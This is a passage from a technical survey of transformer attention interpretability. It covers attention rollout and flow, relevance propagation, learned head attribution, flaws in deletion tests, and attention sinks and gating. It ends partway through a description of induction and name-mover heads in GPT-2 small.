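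Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so "not" scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. Flow takes far longer to compute on long texts.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. It blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the word's attention score. Raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, against 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer, where positions still correspond to words, reached 0.69. On a small BERT model that classifies film reviews, rollout correlated only slightly better with gradients than raw attention did (0.13 against 0.09).

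Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it always sets the residual stream's share at one half. It also produces the same map for every class, such as "positive" and "negative". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this by combining attention with gradients for the chosen class. In models that generate text from left to right, rollout favours early tokens because every later position can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended correcting for it.

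### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as the total relevance and distributes it backward through the network. Each component passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, then x₁ receives 2x₁, the amount y would fall if x₁ were set to zero. In a purely linear network, LRP therefore gives the leave-one-out scores in one backward pass, without running the model separately for each word.

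An attention head isn't linear, since it multiplies weights by value vectors and computes both from the input. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of that name, splits the credit equally. If one entry of the head's output has relevance R, then the weight and the value at position t each receive

½ × (aₜvₜ / Σₛ aₛvₛ) × R

where vₜ now stands for that single entry of the value vector. The weights' half then travels back through the softmax to the queries and keys. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants. It drops the ½, sends all the relevance through the value vectors and gives the queries and keys none. Achtibat and colleagues considered that unfaithful, because the model computes its weights from the input too.

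*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's equal split violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks computing the same function should receive the same explanation. Its example multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. In a network that computes (2 × 3) × 4, AttnLRP gives half of the 24 to the 4 and splits the other 12 equally between the 2 and the 3. In a network that computes 2 × (3 × 4), it gives 12 to the 2 and 6 to each of the others. The 2 and the 4 swap scores although the function is the same. Leave-one-out gives all three numbers 24 in both networks, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

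You et al. then built two small image classifiers that used attention without softmax and computed the same function, but grouped the multiplications differently. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this regrouping, so the experiment suggests but doesn't demonstrate that AttnLRP has a weakness in ordinary transformers.

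Their comparison on BERT is more relevant to practice. The table shows each method's correlation with leave-one-out on film-review sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB). It also shows a deletion gap, which is the difference in output between removing the lowest-scoring words first and removing the highest-scoring words first. Larger gaps are better. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

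| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, sending relevance only through the value vectors more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. On IMDB it made almost no difference.

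CP-LRP gives attention weights no separate credit, and the scores on SST improved without it. The method still uses the weights, because each position's share is proportional to aₜ. For a head that writes directly to a logit, the shares add up to the contribution cₜ. The SST result fits a view of attention weights as multipliers, which matter through the content they multiply and explain little when a heat map shows them alone.

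The queries and keys may still be important. Deleting a word makes the model recompute its attention, so leave-one-out includes any effect that runs through the weights. AttnLRP may estimate that effect badly because it replaces the softmax with a linear approximation. If two positions each have a score of 10, each has a weight of 0.5. Lowering one score to 0 reduces its weight by almost 0.5, but a linear approximation at the original scores predicts a fall of 2.5. You et al. found that skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers, and that AttnLRP's rule could be better in early layers.

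Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. In the table, it separates important words from unimportant ones less well than either form of LRP, and the difference is large on IMDB. When a long review repeats its evidence, deleting any one phrase barely changes the output. A correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out therefore doesn't directly measure how accurately a method identifies important words.

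### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let deletion experiments determine how much each head counts. Their method, AT2, scores a source, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, by

score(s) = Σ θₕ × aₕ(s)

The sum runs over every head h in every layer. Here aₕ(s) is head h's attention to source s, averaged over the words of the answer, and θₕ is a coefficient that is the same for every text.

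In an invented example with two heads, θ is 2.0 for the first head and 0.1 for the second. Source A receives attention of 0.3 from the first head and 0.1 from the second, while source B receives 0.05 and 0.8. Averaging the heads ranks B first, by 0.425 to 0.2. AT2 weights each head's attention by θ and ranks A first, by 0.61 to 0.18, because it has learned that the second head's attention is a weak predictor of what the answer depends on.

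To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 training examples and made 32 altered versions of each, blocking attention to a random set of tokens, half of them on average. For each version, they recorded how likely the model was to still produce its original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens tracked that likelihood as closely as possible. The procedure takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model.

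The experiments compared AT2 with a more compute-intensive method that runs fresh deletions for every new answer and fits scores to that answer alone. They used two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One measure was how far the answer's log-probability fell after deleting the five top-scoring sources. The other was how well the summed scores ranked the effects of random deletions. On both measures, AT2 performed about as well as the fresh deletions and consistently better than gradients or average attention, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. AT2 coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself.

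Deleting parts of the input anew for each answer takes at least 32 runs of the model to match AT2, which takes less than half the time of one run. At that rate, the time saved makes up for AT2's training time after about 2,000 answers.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to discard unimportant passages before a model answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and its answers improved. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the approach to images, using each head's attention to predict what would happen if part of an image were hidden from the model.

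AT2 is the best evidence in this group that attention weights contain usable information about importance, but the weights become reliable only after deletion experiments have identified which heads to rely on. Both the training and the tests define importance by blocking attention to tokens, so the results are weaker evidence about other ways of removing tokens.

One coefficient per head can correct for a head that generally matters little, but not for a single position whose value vector is unusually short. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that the scores ignore interactions between sources, and that a model attends to evidence for both "cat" and "dog" when both are likely outputs. The evidence for "dog" may therefore score highly even when the model writes "cat".

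### A cheaper score without training

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, proposed a score called MACS that needs no training, no gradients and no deletions. For each input token i, it takes the largest attention weight that any head gives the token in each layer l, and multiplies the results across layers:

Cᵢ = Πₗ (0.8 × maxₕ aₗₕ(i) + 0.2)

The 0.2 stops one layer of near-zero attention from wiping out a token's score. The method first takes any attention to words the model has already generated and divides it equally among the input tokens, though this step made almost no difference.

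The product is higher for tokens that receive steady attention across layers. Over three layers, a token with a maximum weight of 0.5 in each gets a factor of 0.6 per layer and scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22. A token with a maximum weight of 0.9 in one layer and 0.05 in the other two gets factors of 0.92, 0.24 and 0.24, and scores 0.92 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.05.

Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama-3.1-8B on 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in an accompanying text. The table's second column shows how well each method ranked the tokens of the correct answer above the rest, where 1 is perfect. The third shows a deletion gap, which is based on how closely the model's new answers matched its original ones as the researchers hid up to 20% of the tokens.

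| Method | Finding the answer | Deletion gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan (lowers attention to each token in turn) | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

The difference between MACS and AttnLRP in the last column is within the margin of error, but MACS used less memory and slowed the model less. On a summarization task, MACS raised peak memory from 16.1 to 18.0 gigabytes and slowed the model from 7.5 to 5.7 tokens a second. AttnLRP raised peak memory to 24.1 gigabytes and slowed the model to 3.5 tokens a second.

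The middle column makes MACS look somewhat better than it is. For methods that produce a new map for every word the model writes, the researchers scored only the best map, which they chose by checking it against the correct answer. AtMan produces only one map, so it couldn't benefit from this choice. A map can also locate the correct answer without showing what the model used, so the deletion gap is better evidence of faithfulness.

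The formula still does surprisingly well without value vectors. The task probably helps, because a model that copies its answer from a text has to read the words it copies, and Lan and colleagues tested faithfulness only on this kind of task. They concede that it is unclear what consistent attention measures, compared with established kinds of importance.

### How deletion tests go wrong

Deletion tests remove the highest-scoring words first and record how fast the output changes. Insertion tests start from an empty input and add the highest-scoring words first, so a good ranking should restore the output quickly. Both tests use inputs unlike the text the model was trained on, such as a review with a fifth of its words missing. The output may therefore change because the input is unnatural rather than because evidence for the prediction is missing.

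Softer tests try to reduce this problem by treating each score as a probability. If a word scores 0.7, the test keeps its vector 70% of the time and otherwise sets it to zero. But Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these tests favor methods that give every word a high score, because those methods keep more of the text. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and last-layer attention kept 17. When tested on whether the kept words preserved the output, random scores got 0.132 and attention got 0.052. Random scores also beat every established method in that comparison, because they left more of the review in place.

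They fix this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π. For instance, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. If the target is 0.6, an α of 0.5 turns them into 0.9 and 0.3. The ranking of the words stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 on five datasets. The table shows the averages; higher is better.

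| Method | Llama, keeping top words | Llama, removing top words | Mistral, keeping top words | Mistral, removing top words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Plain gradients | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

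When the amount of text is controlled, random scores drop to last place in the first test. They remain competitive in the second, which should lower confidence in every method listed. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, is like cₜ in that it multiplies an attention term by the value vector and a direction that matters for the output. Its lead on Llama comes mostly from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where the numbers are several times larger than elsewhere. Without BoolQ, last-layer attention averages 0.57 in the Llama removal test, ahead of Grad-ELLM at 0.55 and plain gradients at 0.54.

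A tester who removes words from the input must also decide whether to let the model recompute its attention. Huang and Chan allow this in these tests, which therefore measure the model's full response. They also describe a version that freezes the original attention weights, so that only the loss of content can change the output. The frozen version favors methods that follow only the value vectors, so a fair comparison should state which version it used.

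### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020) challenge all this work most directly in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They ask why anyone would explain a model through its attention when saliency methods, which they take to include gradients, relevance propagation and deletion, are available. They argue that people who read attention maps usually want to know which input words mattered to a prediction. Saliency methods are designed to measure this and take account of the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step along the way. Attention conveniently supplies one number per word, but that is no reason to prefer it.

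The argument about aims is sound, and AT2 is in effect consistent with it, since it trains attention to predict the effects of deletion. The evidence for saliency methods is much more mixed. The methods differ greatly, so replacing attention with saliency is good advice only for some of them. Integrated gradients had no correlation with leave-one-out on BERT, plain gradients did worse than AT2, and neither clearly beat last-layer attention in Huang and Chan's tests. Relevance propagation did far better, and deletion is accurate but slow.

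### Why the scores don't add up

The rival methods have a problem of their own. If a word has a score of 2, it is natural to expect the output to fall by 2 without it, and two such words to account for 4. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a transformer can't behave this way across all texts. An additive model has the form

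F = b + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ)

where b is a constant and w(t) is the fixed score of token t. If the input is "perfect", then "perfect perfect", then "perfect perfect perfect", F must rise by w("perfect") each time. In a transformer without position information, every copy has the same value vector. The attention weights sum to one, so a head that averages two or ten identical vectors returns the same vector. Every later layer then receives the same input as before, and the output never changes. The only additive models a transformer can match are constants and those that depend on the first token alone. The proof also covers scores that vary with a word's position.

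Real transformers have position information, so they could in principle tell the three inputs apart. Many also begin each text with a special marker, which changes the average. If the marker and every copy of "perfect" have equal query-key scores, one, two and three copies receive 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 of the attention. The output can then rise, but in shrinking steps, unless later layers undo the averaging. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size can't learn to undo it in general. They trained unmodified BERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. When they gave the trained models one word repeated many times, the outputs were almost constant.

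This affects LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score words by altering the input and observing how the output changes. LIME fits an additive model explicitly, and it is natural to read the scores from SHAP and LRP as additive too. AT2 also predicts the effect of a deletion by adding up scores. But AT2 only needs an additive model to be a good approximation for deletions from one particular text, and its results suggest that it often is.

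As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues give each word two scores, a value v and an importance s, and predict the output as

F = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

This has the form of a single attention head. Suppose "great" has v = 2 and s = 0, and "the" has v = 1 and s = −3. Alone, "great" gives an output of 2 and "the" gives an output of 1. When they appear together, "the" receives 5% of the weight and the output is 1.95. "The" therefore raises the output when it is alone and lowers it when it is next to "great", so no single score can describe its effect.

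When the researchers deleted up to ten random words from a text, this two-score model predicted the outputs with up to 70% less error than its closest competitor. It had no such advantage in ranking words. In a deletion test on IMDB reviews, where lower is better, the two scores combined into one averaged 0.032 over three models, the same as SHAP. LRP averaged 0.041, integrated gradients 0.502 and plain gradients 0.537. Single scores can therefore rank words sensibly even when they can't be added up to predict the model's output.

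## Attention sinks: large weights that carry almost nothing

In many language models, the first token in the text receives the most attention, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink in 2023, while trying to let a model read an endless stream of text. To save memory, they kept the key and value vectors of only the most recent tokens. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) that this worked until the first few tokens dropped out of memory. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, then rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four initial tokens prevented this, although those tokens carry almost no meaning.

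Rizwan and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured a 15-billion-parameter model that placed 46.7% of its attention on the first token, averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer. If those weights measured importance, the first token would be the main input to nearly every prediction.

### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

An attention head's weights must sum to one, even when no token contains information useful to the head. Attending to ordinary tokens would then add unwanted content to the residual stream, which later layers would have to handle. The head can avoid this by placing nearly all its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero, which keeps its output close to zero too.

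Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call this an adaptive null operation, because the same head can switch itself off for some tokens and work normally for others. They prove that the sink's value vector must be short. Suppose a head places a weight of at least 1 − ε on the sink and produces an output no longer than δ. Then

‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where vₛ is the sink's value vector and V is the length of the longest value vector. The other positions share a weight of at most ε, so together they can add a vector no longer than εV, which is too short to cancel a long one from the sink. If V is 8, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.13.

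### Testing whether the sink does anything

Fesser and colleagues tested this account by training a single attention head on sequences of 32 random vectors. The head had to leave some vectors unchanged, by adding nothing, and turn the others into zero, by adding each vector's opposite. They set aside the first position as a possible sink and did not count its output towards the error.

The head learned to use the first position as a sink. It put 99.3% of its attention there for vectors that needed no change, and 1.2% for the others. After the output matrix was applied, the sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary positions. The researchers then changed either the sink's value vector or the attention to it, and measured the mean squared error on the task. The last two columns show how much the outputs changed. For comparison, the entries of the input vectors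 have a standard deviation of 1.

| Intervention | Error | Change where the head should add nothing | Change where it should add something |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0187 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | 0.0187 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Put an ordinary value vector there | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Block the sink and rescale the other weights | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

Erasing the sink's value vector made no difference, so the sink carried no content that the model needed. Putting ordinary content there did great damage, which shows that the large weights would transmit any content placed there. Blocking the sink raised the error almost eightfold because the head then had to use ordinary vectors at positions where it should have added nothing.

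The weight on a sink therefore has a causal effect even though the sink contributes nothing. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a sink with a value alignment of 0, and 0.1 to "France" with a value alignment of 2.0 towards "Paris". Their contributions to the logit of "Paris" are 0 and 0.2. Blocking the sink raises the weight on "France" to 1 and its contribution to 2.0. The sink's contribution cₜ is correctly 0, but it doesn't show that attending to the sink cut the head's effect on the logit to a tenth.

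The experiment shows that a softmax head can learn this solution, but not how often language models use it, because the researchers designed the task to require a null operation and included a convenient place to perform it. Their tests on pretrained networks covered only vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens.

Many sinks in those networks behaved like the toy one. Others, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcast sinks, had value vectors of ordinary length and added much the same vector at every position. Setting these value vectors to zero substantially changed the network's final description of the image. Replacing them with the sink's value vector from a different image changed the description much less, so they seem to add mostly a fixed offset rather than information about the particular image. Both kinds of sink produce the same bright column in an attention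 map.

In language models, value vector lengths give some support to the null account. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained models of several sizes from scratch. The value vector at the first position was on average 0.42 times as long as those at later positions with 124 million parameters, and 0.36 times as long with 350 million. These vectors are short but not close to zero. The averages include heads that may not use the first position as a sink, so they probably understate how short its value vector is in heads that do.

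### How the first position becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the formation of sinks in two families of language models, Llama and Qwen. It starts with the fact that the first token can attend only to itself:

1. Because there is nothing else to read, the attention heads apply the same fixed transformation to the first token in every text.
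2. This turns its vector towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward networks amplify enormously, which produces huge values in a few entries of the residual stream.
3. Before the next layer reads the vector, normalization shrinks it to a standard size. The huge entries dominate what is left, so the result is nearly identical whatever the token was.
4. The first position therefore has almost the same key in every text, and a head can learn queries that match this key by default.

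In all seven models checked, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed these huge values when placed first, and they rarely did in other positions. But the huge values are not essential to sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with extra normalization, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, while the sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are among the heads, fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

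GPT-2 forms attention sinks differently. Its heads add a learned constant, called a bias, to every query, so each head favours certain keys whichever token the query comes from. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* that the first position's key matches this bias unusually well. Tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average weight of 0.563. Setting the bias to zero reduced this weight to 0.251. Replacing the vector that marks position 1 with the one that marks position 2 reduced it to 0.017. Erasing the first word barely changed the weight, leaving it at 0.561.

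Other architectures lack the query bias or another part of this circuit and still form sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that there is no universal mechanism, so a repair designed for one trained model may not work on another. That sinks form in different ways also suggests that something in training favors them, and the null account is one possible explanation.

### Giving the head an off switch

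If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a head with another way to do so should not need one. Qiu and colleagues tried this with a head gate, which scales the head's output after it has averaged the value vectors:

ỹ = g ⊙ y, with g = σ(Gx)

Here y is the head's output, x is the current vector at the position doing the reading, and G is a learned matrix. The function σ keeps each entry of g between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When g is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

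Using this gate throughout training reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activations, averaged over layers, from about 1,053 to about 94. The production model Qwen3-Next uses this design (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*).

Sun and colleagues then asked which property of the gate removes the sink. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the gate.

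| What sets the gate | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Current vector, separately for each entry of each head's output | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Current vector, separately for each head | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Current vector, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| The token's original vector | 31.1% | 10.0 |
| The position alone | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| A learned constant for each head | 41.3% | 10.1 |

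Sinks nearly disappeared only when the gate could switch off individual heads in response to the current context. This supports the null account more strongly than the fall from 46.7% to 4.8% alone, because it shows that not every learned rescaling of the output would have had the same effect. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that a gate shared across heads left 30.1% of attention on the first token.

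OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a different remedy, the sink logit. It adds one learned number b per head to the softmax, as if there were an extra position that no token occupies:

aₜ = exp(sₜ) / (exp(b) + Σᵣ exp(sᵣ))

Here sₜ is the head's score for position t, and the sum runs over all real positions r. The extra position has a value vector of exactly zero, so any weight on it adds nothing to the output. The weights on the real tokens no longer have to add up to one.

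For example, let b be 3 and let a head see two tokens. If both have a score of 0, each gets a weight of about 0.05 and the extra position gets about 0.91. If one token's score rises to 6, that token gets about 0.95 and the extra position gets about 0.05. The head is off by default and turns on when a token is a good match.

Wang compared models of 350 million parameters with and without a sink logit, which acts as an extra position that can receive attention. Adding it reduced the first position's share of attention from 11% to 0.7% and returned that position's value vector to normal length, while the extra position received 53%. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 20 billion parameters, the extra position receives between 34% and 48%.

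The 53% is much more than the 11% that the ordinary model placed on its first token, and another of Wang's measurements suggests where the rest had been. For each head and text, Wang picked out the quarter of positions with the shortest value vectors. The ordinary model gave these positions 46% of its attention, while the model with a sink logit gave them 13%. Heads may therefore put idle weight on many tokens with short value vectors, and deleting only the first column of an attention map would leave much of it in place.

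### Switching a head off and filtering what it reads

The head gate depends on the position that is reading. Other designs compute a gate from each value vector and apply it before the head averages them. Wang argues that such a gate also suppresses unwanted content in what the head reads, and calls this noise filtering. Wang calls a head's null option "abstention", meaning that the head adds nothing to the residual stream. This is unrelated to a model declining a question.

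If gⱼ is the gate on position j, the head's output can be rewritten as

Σⱼ aⱼgⱼvⱼ = Z Σⱼ ãⱼvⱼ, with Z = Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ and ãⱼ = aⱼgⱼ / Z

A gate on the value vectors therefore has the same effect as changing the attention weights from a to ã and then scaling the whole output by Z. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and gates of 0.1 and 0.9. Then Z is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, and the effective weights are 0.31 and 0.69. The first position has four times the weight of the second in the attention map, but the second has more than twice the influence if their value vectors are equally long.

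To separate the two functions, Wang trained models with a sink logit, which provides only the null option, and then added a gate that depends on the content of each value vector. The table shows the reduction in prediction error in nats (units of log-probability) per token, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Gain from the sink logit | Further gain from the value gate |
|---|---|---|
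| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0036 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0065 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0054 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | 0.0089 |

The null option accounted for most of the gain in the smallest models and about half in the larger ones. Wang suggests that larger models are better at using a sink as an off switch, so a built-in one helps them less. All the gains are small, and the evidence at the largest size is weak because the three runs gave gains of 0.0013, 0.0026 and 0.0271 from the sink logit.

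Adding a value gate alone did not remove the sink. In models with 124 million parameters, the first position received 7.1% of attention with the gate and 6.0% without it. With the gate, the first position's value vector was no longer short, because the gate suppressed it instead. A heat map that corrects for the length of value vectors would overstate the first position's contribution in this model unless it measured them after the gate.

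Wang also corrupted the shortest quarter of the value vectors by adding material from unrelated texts. A moderate dose raised the ordinary 124-million-parameter model's loss by 0.110 nats. The loss of the model with a sink logit rose by only 0.021, and that model had placed 20% of its attention on the corrupted positions, compared with 36% in the ordinary model. A third model, whose gate closed on short value vectors, placed 44% of its attention there, but its loss rose by only 0.042. Attention weights alone would have wrongly predicted a larger rise for this model than for the ordinary one. At twice the dose, the corrupted vectors became long enough to pass through the gate, and the third model did worse than the ordinary one. These results come from one trained model per design.

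### Whether models need sinks

Kim and colleagues question whether a gate works by removing the sink from the attention map. They show mathematically that a head gate can shrink what the sink adds to the output without changing any attention weight. In a Qwen model with about a billion parameters and a head gate, the strongest pattern across positions in the output often followed the attention to the sink, and this pattern was much weaker after the gate.

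Their own measurements show that the weights change too. They trained Pythia-410M, a smaller language model, with and without a gate. The first token's average share of attention was 8.4% without the gate and 1.3% with it. The two findings are compatible because training with a gate removes most of the sink, and the gate then weakens what remains each time the model runs.

It is less clear that the gate specifically targets the sink. By raw size, it kept 4.7% of the energy in patterns that followed the sink closely and 4.4% in those that did not, so it reduced both almost equally. Only after the researchers put all the features on a common scale did a difference appear, with the gate keeping 74% of the sink-related patterns and 94.5% of the others.

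Rizwan and colleagues report that gating did not have its published effect in their models, but that changing the training objective, with the same architecture, removed nearly all of the sink. Their models had about a million parameters, thousands of times fewer than those of Qiu and colleagues, so the failure is weak evidence about gates in large models.

There is fairly strong evidence that models can do without sinks. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the gates that nearly eliminated sinks left perplexity unchanged or slightly better. When they trained an ungated model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, and perplexity again did not change. They infer that sinks mainly help some heads concentrate on nearby words by letting them ignore distant ones.

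However, Wang cites a 2026 paper by Ran-Milo for the claim that sinks are necessary in some tasks. The toy task of Fesser and colleagues suggests why this could be true. A softmax head that must add something for some tokens and nothing for others needs somewhere to put its weight when it adds nothing, and the error rose sharply when the researchers removed that place. This doesn't contradict the results with gates, because a gated head has another way to add nothing. Xiao and colleagues' models collapsed without their first tokens because they had learned to rely on them as sinks during training. A model trained with gates may never develop a sink.

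Removing one kind of sink can also increase another. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with head gates, null sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate route for information that every position needs reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. The version with the fewest broadcast sinks had that route but no gates, and it did worse than the ordinary network on all three image tests, so counting sinks is a poor way to judge a design.

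### What a sink does to a heat map

In a map of raw attention, the sink takes up most of the colour scale, which makes the other weights hard to read. Deleting the sink's column and rescaling the other weights to sum to one fixes this, but it can make the map more misleading. Suppose a head gives 95% of its weight to the sink, 4% to "France" and 1% to "The". After rescaling, the map shows 80% on "France" and 20% on "The", so a head that was almost inactive appears to attend strongly to "France".

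Kobayashi and colleagues' correction for value-vector length avoids this problem if it starts from the original weights. The sink's score shrinks, and the score for "France" stays low because its weight is only 0.04. The sink's weight is worth recording separately because it shows how far the head has switched off. Researchers have also tried using sink scores to warn of errors.

Methods that combine attention weights across layers make the problem worse. Attention rollout ignores value vectors, so it counts information as coming from the first token when that information never left it. The error grows with each layer that has a sink, because each one attributes more of the result to the same token.

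Maps from models with an off switch need different care. In a model with a sink logit, the weights on real tokens may add up to only 0.1, and a program that rescales each row for display would hide this. In a model with head gates, the weights still add up to one when the gate is almost closed, so the map looks the same whether the head is on or off. The contribution of position t then becomes

cₜ = aₜ × (u · W(g ⊙ vₜ))

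where u is the output direction of the word and W is the head's output matrix. If every entry of g is 0.02, each contribution is a fiftieth of what the weights and value vectors alone would suggest.

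## Attention heads that copy, retrieve or suppress a word

An attention map is much more informative once researchers know what the head does with the words it attends to. They have worked this out for a number of heads, partly by studying the trained weights and partly by changing the model's internals and observing the output. These results are the strongest evidence that attention patterns can explain behaviour. Some of these heads make a word less likely by attending to it.

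### Where a head looks and what it writes

An attention head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what information from those tokens it adds to its output. Researchers can therefore examine each pair of matrices separately, without running the model on a text.

To examine the writing half, researchers can take the vector for one word, such as "love", assume the head gives it all its attention, and use direct logit attribution to calculate what the head would add to every word's logit. If attending to a word usually raises that word's own logit, the head copies; if it usually lowers that logit, the head suppresses.

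A similar calculation with the query and key matrices gives the attention score between any two words, which shows which words the head would attend to. Both calculations assume that each position holds information about only one word, which is a poor assumption in later layers. Their results are therefore hypotheses that researchers still have to test on real text.

### Induction heads

The simplest case is an induction head, which continues "Harry" with "Potter" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the general pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Since the rule depends on the earlier text rather than on memorized pairs, it should work even on nonsense. Researchers identify induction heads by showing a model a sequence of random tokens twice and checking whether, during the repeat, a head attends to the token that followed the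 current one the first time and raises that token's logit.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models rely on induction heads to predict artificial sequences. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than it had with those heads intact. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference.

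The role of induction heads beyond such sequences is less clear. The 2022 paper argues that they play a major role in in-context learning generally, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes this ability to a different group, function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate. The two groups barely overlap, but function-vector heads also score fairly high on the test for induction. A head can therefore show the attention pattern of an induction head but matter mainly for something else.

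### One sentence through GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a whole behaviour through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across many such sentences, it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

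Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, so that the copy had no right answer. They then ran the original again, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from the copy. If the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head had been raising "Mary" relative to "John". Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large effect, and they named these heads name movers.

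At the last word of the sentence, "to", the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check what these heads output, the researchers calculated what would happen if each head attended fully to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring words in the head's output in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

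To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", the researchers patched other heads' contributions to the name movers' queries, then repeated the procedure one step further back. The table shows the main parts of the circuit they found.

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | the second "John" | the first "John", or the word after it | where the first "John" is |
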